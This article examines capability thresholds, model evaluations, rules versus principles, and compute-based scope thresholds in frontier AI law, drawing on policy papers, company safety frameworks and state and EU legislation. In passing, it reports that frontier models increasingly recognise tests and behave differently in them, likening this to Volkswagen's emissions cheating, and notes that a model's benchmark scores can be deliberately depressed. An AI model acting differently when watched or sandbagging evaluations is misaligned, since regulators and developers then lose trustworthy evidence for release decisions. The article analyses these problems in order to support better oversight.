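# Capability thresholds and the timing of model evaluations in frontier AI regulation

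## What are capability thresholds and model evaluations, and what would a law do with them?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers a required action once an AI model reaches it, or once the developer cannot show that the model falls below it. A model evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do or tends to do. AI companies began combining the two in voluntary policies in 2023, and the European Union and some American states have since put parts of this approach into law. Both terms are used in regulating frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A model can leave this category without changing, because better ones have appeared.

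### Why a finished model needs testing

A frontier model acquires its abilities in training, and its developer finds out afterwards what they are. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that developers could therefore produce models skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without intending to. Abilities can also emerge later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, July 2023), a summary of a longer white paper, notes that researchers have regularly drawn new capabilities out of existing models by training them further, giving them tools or wording requests differently.

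Shevlane and colleagues divide the tests for extreme risks into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alignment evaluations measure whether it has a propensity to do so. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Capability thresholds mostly build on this assumption, because they concern what a malicious user could do with a model and not how likely such a user is to get access to it.

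For biological weapons, testers can work with biologists to write questions about the difficult steps, then compare the model's long answers with those of experts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes this method and some more elaborate ones. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with uplift trials, which assess how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

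Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do through careful prompting, further training, tools, and scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out a long task in steps). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that elicitation can raise measured ability significantly and that the best approach differs between models. A model that passes a hard test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with too little effort. A newer difficulty is that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to behave differently in it, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

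This asymmetry explains why the definition of a capability threshold includes cases where tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### From a test result to a duty

A law that uses capability thresholds and model evaluations works in four steps. The law identifies the models it covers. Someone, usually the developer, evaluates a covered model and then compares the result with a threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the law imposes a duty.

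Companies' own versions of the last two links are called "if-then commitments". In Bengio and colleagues' example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the biological case in more detail and sets two conditions. Users inside and outside the company must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, must also be secure against theft, because anyone who has them can get around the safeguards. A developer that cannot meet the first condition must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot meet the second, it must secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such abilities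 until its security improves. Crossing the same threshold can therefore have little effect on a developer or stop its work, depending on what protections it has ready.

Developers can also have duties to the state. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices, suggests that companies inform the relevant authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, after putting safeguards in place and reassessing the remaining risk. Shevlane and colleagues go further and envisage a mature regime in which a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before it proceeds with a risky training run.

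A model's abilities can grow past a capability threshold between tests. An alert threshold is a lower test result that triggers action before the model reaches the capability threshold. The UK government recommends such buffers to guard against what it calls "overshooting".

### Scope, capability and risk

Writers on the subject use "threshold" to mean three different things. Suppose a developer is training a model that may help a novice make a biological weapon.

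A scope threshold decides whether the law covers a model or its developer. A common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that a developer can measure compute easily and forecast it early in development, which makes it a sensible first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they know about pathogens. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about the proper role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

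A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do to reach it. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a similar threshold of significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Uplift trials and expert questions are directly relevant to such thresholds.

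A risk threshold is the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that a society or company will accept. In the example, it might limit how much the model may raise the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues use a 0.01% increase to illustrate what a company could be accepting when it deploys a system. Older industries have actual figures. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

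Equally capable models can pose different risks. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen poses less risk behind a closely monitored service than as a file that anyone can download. The risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Measures that are closer to the harm itself are harder to take.

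Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to harm, for example from advice on laboratory protocols to a successful attack and then to deaths. It uses the risk model to find the level of biological ability at which the risk would exceed the limit if nobody added safeguards, and that level becomes the capability threshold. By their account, companies in 2024 mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was, which can make thresholds stricter than they need to be. They still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for actual decisions, because estimates of risk from AI remain too unreliable for that purpose.

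The sources name thresholds inconsistently, so what a threshold measures is a better guide than its name. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for levels of capability, and the UK government's list used the same term for assessment results tied to dangerous capabilities.

### Four places to write a requirement

Schuett and colleagues distinguish three layers of law, each of which usually adds detail to the one above. Company policies form a fourth layer. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what each layer might contribute in the biological case.

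| Layer | Who writes it | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament | Developers must test for help with biological weapons and keep the risk acceptably low |
| Agency regulation | A government agency or regulator | Tests must take place before release, and the results must go to the agency |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | How to select novices for an uplift trial and how to report the outcome |
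| Company policy | The developer | The test scores at which that company's safeguards come into force |

In this scheme, an EU "Regulation" such as the AI Act is a statute despite its name, and the Commission's delegated and implementing acts correspond to agency regulation.

Standards and company policies start out voluntary, but a statute can give them legal force. Schuett and colleagues explain that in the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. This leaves most of the details of the binding duty to a privately written document.

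The layers also change at different speeds. Statutes usually take longest, and standards bodies can be slow too when they need consensus among many parties. Companies can change their policies in weeks. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. This speed helps when the science changes, but it also lets a company loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one.

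### How the idea reached the statute book

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that a responsible scaling policy would specify what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. Such documents are now known more broadly as safety frameworks. METR hoped that they would serve as a testbed for later regulation. After some readers worried that its text might seem to offer them as an alternative to regulation, METR revised it in October 2023 to say that it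 did not intend them as a substitute, "now or in the future".

The UK government published its list of nine practices on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The first was "responsible capability scaling". The government wanted each threshold tied to observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for predefined tests to detect every risk reliably, and it made none of the practices mandatory.

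At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below those thresholds, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and can define them by capability, estimated risk or other factors. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024) reports that 27 countries separately agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

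In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the companies' promises but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks.

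*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This description fits the AI Act least well, since the EU passed it in May 2024, when only three companies had published frameworks. The Code of Practice that supplemented the Act in 2025 resembles the frameworks much more closely, since it calls for measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities.

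These laws leave much of the chain from test to duty to developers, though legislatures could have chosen otherwise. A legislature could require only that each developer adopt a scaling policy, with the law describing the policy's purpose and main components. Or, as Schuett and colleagues note, it could set the capability thresholds itself and prescribe which evaluations to run and when. The first kind of requirement is a principle, which states a goal and leaves the method to the company, while a rule prescribes or forbids a particular act. The central design question is how much of the chain the law itself should fix, and the answer can differ from link to link. For example, a statute might set the date of a test by rule and govern its content only by a principle that the test must be adequate.

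## Should the law state a purpose or set specific rules, and who should fill in the details?

A law on frontier AI can set specific rules or state broad principles. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. Drivers know in advance what the speed limit forbids, and a camera can check whether they obeyed. Under the principle, drivers must judge the road, the weather and the traffic for themselves, and a court may later disagree with them. For frontier AI, their example of a rule is that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Their example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure.

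Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they write it, but the content of a principle emerges later, as companies decide how to comply and regulators judge what they did. Principles also go by other names. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the UK government, calls them "goals". Economists often call them "standards", which should not be confused with technical standards.

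### Fit, certainty and gaming

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour fits some cases badly, since it forbids driving 75 on an empty road at dawn and permits driving 70 in thick fog. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers conduct that needs no regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out conduct that does.

Rules about AI are prone to being too broad or too narrow, because their drafters have to define things that engineers have not settled. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. It is unclear, for example, whether a pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments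 and picks the best results. A broad definition would catch routine engineering, and a narrow one could miss the systems that prompted the proposal.

Principles mostly avoid this problem, because companies and regulators apply them to the facts of each case. But they also create uncertainty, because two developers can read "safe and secure" differently and learn who was right only when a regulator acts. Schuett and colleagues add that principles cost more to enforce, leave room for biased or arbitrary decisions, and can make it unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong. Decker reports that some scholars suspect policymakers in financial services liked principles because this lack of clarity let them shift the blame for failures to companies.

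A company can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Regulators had a precise limit and a repeatable procedure, and the cars passed. The software was illegal, so this was fraud and not just use of a loophole, but the predictable test made it possible. AI evaluations face a similar problem, because frontier models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them, and this can happen without any engineer intending it.

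Decker gives examples of both detailed rules and broad principles failing. Some studies attribute the collapses of Enron and WorldCom partly to accountants who complied creatively with detailed accounting rules. American nursing home inspectors struggled because no list of prescriptions could capture an aim such as "a homelike environment". But when regulators moved to principles, some companies expected laxer enforcement. Smaller firms did too much or too little to comply, and an industry of compliance consultants grew up. Decker warns that little research has compared the two approaches systematically, so these cases show how each approach can fail, but not which works better on average.

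### When a rule is worth the cost of writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and principles as a comparison of costs. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out the right content in advance. Principles cost more to use because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and a court or regulator has to interpret them again when judging what those people did.

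Whether a rule or a principle takes less effort overall depends on how often it is applied. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule takes 10 units of effort to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 2 to write and 3 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule takes 10 + *n* units and the principle 2 + 3*n*. The principle takes less effort for a single case (5 units against 11), but the two are equal at four cases (14 units each), and the rule takes less from the fifth case onwards. After twenty cases, the rule has taken 30 units and the principle 62.

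There can be many cases even though few companies develop frontier AI, because every decision for which a company has to interpret the requirement counts as a case, and a developer that tests many versions of each model makes many such decisions. The small number of companies is therefore a weaker reason to favour principles than it seems. The speed of technical change probably matters more. If new techniques force lawmakers to rewrite the rule after every three cases, each batch of three costs 13 under the rule, compared with 9 under a principle that is already in place. With these numbers, each version of the rule must last for more than five cases to cost less than the principle.

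This calculation leaves out the harm that a bad decision causes. Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a principle whose content is decided only after they have acted. This drawback of principles is serious when the act is irreversible. A ruling that a developer should not have published a model's weights does little good once thousands of people have copied them. Decker reports a similar view, that rules will always be a necessary backstop where conduct could cause widespread and catastrophic harm.

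Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance, two questions that debates about AI law often treat as one. For example, the rule "Evaluate every model before release" settles in advance when testing must happen but contains almost no detail. A legislature may know enough to write this rule even if it knows too little to write a test protocol.

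### What happened in nuclear power

American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Decker, the presidential inquiry concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons" and that staff training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards regulation based on principles. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had become clear that the detailed requirements could not prevent major accidents, yet they also seemed too burdensome.

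The history of nuclear regulation can support arguments both against and for detailed AI rules. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the regulators initially knew more than the industry did. AI regulators started out knowing less. If well-informed officials wrote rules that failed to prevent accidents, badly informed ones will probably do worse. However, the Commission loosened its approach after decades of watching reactors run, and it had its own experts to judge what operators proposed. A new AI agency would have to supervise broad duties without that experience.

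*Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends a third approach, management-based regulation, which requires companies to manage their own risks through internal planning and procedures. Coglianese and Crum compare prescriptive rules to guardrails and management-based regulation to a leash, which leaves room to move but protects others only while someone holds the handle firmly. According to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, their main reason is that AI is too varied for a prescriptive approach.

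The difference between management-based regulation and principles can matter in AI, though many scholars treat them as the same thing. A principle such as keeping risk acceptably low concerns the result, so a company can breach it despite having excellent procedures. Management-based regulation may require only that a company have a risk plan and follow it, in which case a company with a poor plan can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. A law that requires safety frameworks is closer to management-based regulation. How much it achieves depends on whether anyone outside the company can reject a weak framework, which is why Coglianese and Crum insist on human oversight.

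### Eight questions to ask about each requirement

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and argue that lawmakers should decide how specific to be for each requirement separately. The right level of specificity can also change over time. Requirements often become more specific as good practice emerges, although in nuclear power they became less specific.

Their first four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

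- How well do experts understand the risk? If they cannot trace the chain of events that leads to harm, or if the danger is changing quickly, a detailed rule may miss it or burden companies for nothing.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk? A rule makes sense where best practices exist and the same conduct suits different companies and situations.
- How important is legal certainty? The more it matters, the stronger the case for a rule, although a long list of technical rules can be harder to follow than a simple principle.
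- How closely do companies' incentives match the purpose of the law? Companies that already want what the law wants can have more freedom. The others need either firm prescriptions or close oversight.

The other four questions concern who should write the details. Lawmakers should ask which body has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's incentives match the law's purpose, and whether a higher body can oversee its work. The answers can favor different bodies. A standards body may know more than a regulator but answer mainly to the industry whose members sit on it. A regulator may care only about preventing accidents and ignore the harm to innovation. In that case, Schuett and colleagues would give more of the work to the standards body.

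They are wary of delegation that nobody can reverse. A regulator can avoid this by keeping the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard counts as complying with the law. It then benefits from the standards body's knowledge and can still withdraw its approval if the standard turns out to be weak.

Current American politics makes the question of updating more pressing. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. If each amendment faces the same obstacle, a test score written into a federal statute could stay there long after researchers have abandoned the test. An agency could more easily update a score set in its own rules. Those who implement a statute also fill in many of its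 details, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in implementing its own law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Why reporting duties can already be specific

Schuett and colleagues apply their questions to the nine practices on the UK government's 2023 list. They treat the results as rough and say they are substantially uncertain about where many of the practices belong on the spectrum.

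| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies | Abstract | Thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | Abstract | Best practices do not exist, and elicitation differs between models |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what governments need to know, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
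| Security, including model weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI flaws | Software companies have long experience with such schemes, but it is often unclear how to fix a flaw in a model |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards that AI can borrow |
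| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities and methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody yet knows the full range of risks that a dataset can pose |

Schuett and colleagues would require developers to have a policy on capability scaling but would not yet set the thresholds in statute. They think the statute could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

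The most abstract rule on evaluations would require "adequate methods" of testing. A slightly more specific rule would list the types of capability to test for, involve independent third parties, and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to deploy. Schuett and colleagues would keep even voluntary standards on evaluations fairly abstract, because it is hard to specify in advance how to elicit a model's capabilities. If a standard fixed the prompts and tools for a test of biological knowledge, users might have better tools a year later, and the test would then understate what the model could do for them. The developer's staff also know best which techniques work on their model, and a government body has trouble matching that knowledge.

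A reporting duty is easier to write because a regulator can ask which tests a company ran, how it ran them and what the results were without knowing which test is best. The same wording still works when the tests change. Companies may want to withhold this information to protect their intellectual property, which is a reason to specify exactly what they must hand over. Governments are also used to collecting information from companies, so Schuett and colleagues see little need for regulators to pass this work to standards bodies. However, a company can report a careless test in full. Specific reporting duties make poor testing easier to notice, but they don't improve it unless somebody acts on the reports.

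For this reason, the abstract duties are only one of three recommendations from Schuett and colleagues. The second is that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply. Regulators would need powers to demand information, investigate, and correct bad practice. They might require a safety case before deployment, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside experts would test models and check that companies had followed their own policies. The third recommendation is that governments urgently build up the expertise to do all this. A law that adopts the broad duties without the oversight leaves out the parts of the plan that make it safe.

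### Seven assumptions, two years on

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues stated seven assumptions behind their advice and said that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of them proved wrong. Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to all seven, though not equally.

1. *Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.* In 2024 Schuett and colleagues could cite assessments that existing systems did not meaningfully increase biological risk. By 2025 several companies were adding safeguards because they could not rule such a risk out. The danger had become a practical concern in release decisions, but "could not rule out" is still a statement of ignorance. People do seem to agree more on where to look. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 position paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names cybersecurity, loss of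 control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as the areas with a clear link to national security. A law could list such areas today. It would be much harder to defend a particular test score in each.

2. *Many safety practices are new.* This is less true of safety frameworks than it was. So many companies have published one that a law requiring a framework no longer asks for anything novel. Testing methods remain unsettled, and the tendency of models to recognise tests has added a problem that the 2024 chapter barely touches on.

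3. *Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices.* They employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. Even ARI, which wants the government to set the standards, accepts that deep technical expertise sits inside the companies. The assumption still looks sound, but it is about inventing methods. It gives no reason to let a company decide whether its own method is good enough.

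4. *Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.* According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. ARI is campaigning for a binding law, and part of its complaint, that companies reinterpreted requirements they had set themselves, is by its own wording an allegation. Still, the assumption looks stronger than it did in 2024. What follows from it is less obvious. Schuett and colleagues admit that bad incentives can count for rules, because companies will abuse their freedom, or for principles, because companies will game the rules. Broken promises are good evidence that someone outside the company must be able to enforce its duties. They are weaker evidence that the duties must be detailed.

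5. *Regulators have little expertise and information.* They should soon have more information, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Expertise is harder to judge. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A government that intervenes over individual models has gained confidence and leverage, but this alone doesn't show how well it understood the test results. Schuett and colleagues suggested that regulators could turn to independent experts in the meantime. ARI notes that an independent private market for checking developers does not yet exist.

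6. *Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.* This assumption has had the least testing, and it may be too optimistic about evaluations. When a model scores low on a dangerous task, a reviewer has to decide whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out. That takes much of the skill needed to design the test in the first place. Reviewers also need a yardstick. Lorica finds it practical in principle to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. The assumption is more convincing for simpler checks, such as whether a company followed its own written plan.

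7. *Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of companies with millions of customers and market values in the billions. The restrictions of June 2026 were a severe example of such uncertainty, since no statute had set out the conditions for release in advance. All three leading developers have recently published blueprints for federal legislation, as ARI notes. They may have several motives, but this at least suggests that companies which can afford uncertainty would still prefer to know the rules.

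On balance, the case for specific rules has become stronger for some requirements. Lawmakers now know enough to require a published framework and testing before release, and to list the areas that tests must cover. The case is weaker for rules that set test methods and passing scores, because most of the knowledge that Schuett and colleagues found missing in 2024 is still missing.

### Transparency, binding standards or supervisors

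Howell (2026) would rely less on frontier law. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not do it alone. Sector regulation works well for banks and hospitals, which already have regulators that know their business. It offers less protection against someone who uses a model to make a weapon, because that person isn't part of a regulated industry. Howell's argument is best read as a case for regulating both frontier models and the industries that use them.

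Voluntary agreements are another option, and they are quick to write and easy to revise. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler) stresses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. The companies' record with earlier promises is a good reason to doubt that another voluntary one will achieve this.

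John Bailey takes a middle position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Bailey argues that the law should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He says transparency also holds developers to safety commitments. His argument agrees with Schuett and colleagues' finding that reporting duties are ready for specific rules, and with the arithmetic about rules that soon need rewriting.

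ARI objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Bailey's side can reply that publication exposes the weakness to researchers, journalists and customers, and that lawmakers will write better rules once they have seen several years of reports. Both replies have some force, but they depend on companies improving their frameworks in response to criticism, or lawmakers writing better rules, before a weak framework allows a catastrophe. Transparency is therefore easiest to defend as a first step if serious harm is still some way off, or if the government has other means of stopping a dangerous release.

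ARI wants Congress to provide those means. It lists six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers may advise on safety standards but must not be the only ones who set them.
- The standards must be mandatory, with final authority in the hands of the government.
- Developers must test models before release and continue afterwards, and publish information about the results.
- The law must contain a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment in the most serious cases.
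- Independent reviewers must verify compliance. The government would do this work first and could hand it over gradually to approved private firms.
- Federal law may displace state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

ARI describes its approach to deployment as "rules-based" and says that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text. But its conditions include several principles. A model must have "adequate safeguards" if it has dangerous capabilities, and the government could halt one that poses "substantial risks to public safety". Someone must still decide what counts as adequate or substantial. The rules in ARI's plan mostly concern who decides and by what procedure, so ARI is closer to Schuett and colleagues than the "rules-based" label suggests. They disagree mainly about how soon the government should write its own standards.

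One objection is that officials know less than the companies, so they will write bad standards and be slow to correct them. ARI's answer is to let developers' expertise inform the standards while the government keeps the final say. This should work better for security practices than for release tests. Officials can learn from developers what a good security practice looks like and then require it of everyone. They will find it harder to use a developer's advice on how strict its own release test should be, because the company has both the best information and the strongest reason to slant it.

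*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by GovAI, favors relying more on regulatory staff than on written rules. Under supervision, a government gives these staff powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use them. A supervisor who visits a developer regularly could ask for another test when a new elicitation technique appears, without waiting for an amended rule. The article argues that frontier AI developers warrant supervision because no other form of regulation can secure the benefits of innovation while avoiding the risks.

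Discretion has well-known dangers. Supervisors may adopt the company's view, treat rivals unequally or give in to political pressure. The article concedes that their accountability is sometimes limited, though it finds that they often use their power effectively. It supports supervision only under three conditions: no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Frontier AI plausibly meets the second condition, given the scale of the possible harm. The third depends on whether governments can hire people who understand the models, which is also the main weakness of Schuett and colleagues' plan. The first is the most open to dispute, since Bailey would try transparency before anything stronger, and ARI would try binding standards.

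The restrictions of June 2026 give critics of discretion a recent example, and ARI insists that the consequences of non-compliance must not depend on "political whims". A legislature could reduce the risk of political interference without writing the technical standards itself. It could let supervisors judge whether a model's tests were adequate, but require them to give written reasons for delaying a release, hear the company's reply within a fixed time, and defend the decision in court if the company appeals.

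## Why do laws count computing power and revenue instead of capability?

A capability threshold works only on models that someone has tested, and nobody can test them all. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP in training, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models. A law therefore needs a scope threshold that identifies, with little effort, which models are worth testing. Companies need one too, because they have to know whether the law covers them before they can prepare to comply.

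Other regulators filter the same way. American environmental officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains parameters, numbers that training adjusts as the model processes tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives a simple formula:

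training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula. The three larger models below fall on different sides of the two best-known thresholds, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's now-rescinded 2023 executive order. The totals match estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

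| Model | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Below both lines |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Between the lines |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | From hardware and training time | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Above both lines |

The hardware method used for Grok-3 multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the training time. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so performing 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips. Real training runs need more chips because they rarely run at full speed.

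Outsiders often lack the figures needed for either method. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. In its tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which computing to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used and many companies fine-tune the same model. A recital in the AI Act supports counting fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well. The narrower count has become less adequate since 2024. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that reinforcement learning, a later stage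 in which a model learns from rewards, has become more important relative to pre-training.

### Why compute makes a good first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute because it does what a first filter needs to do. They still call it a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute is only loosely linked to capability, and capability is only loosely linked to risk.

The measure a law uses has to be known early. Large training runs cost so much that companies calculate the compute beforehand, so a law can require them to protect the model against theft while it is still being trained. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training.

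A legal threshold also has to be hard to evade. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, and therefore usually a safer one. But it can deliberately score low on a benchmark without giving up much of the model's real ability.

Computing thresholds also leave most universities and small companies out of scope because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run. Cloud providers can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design.

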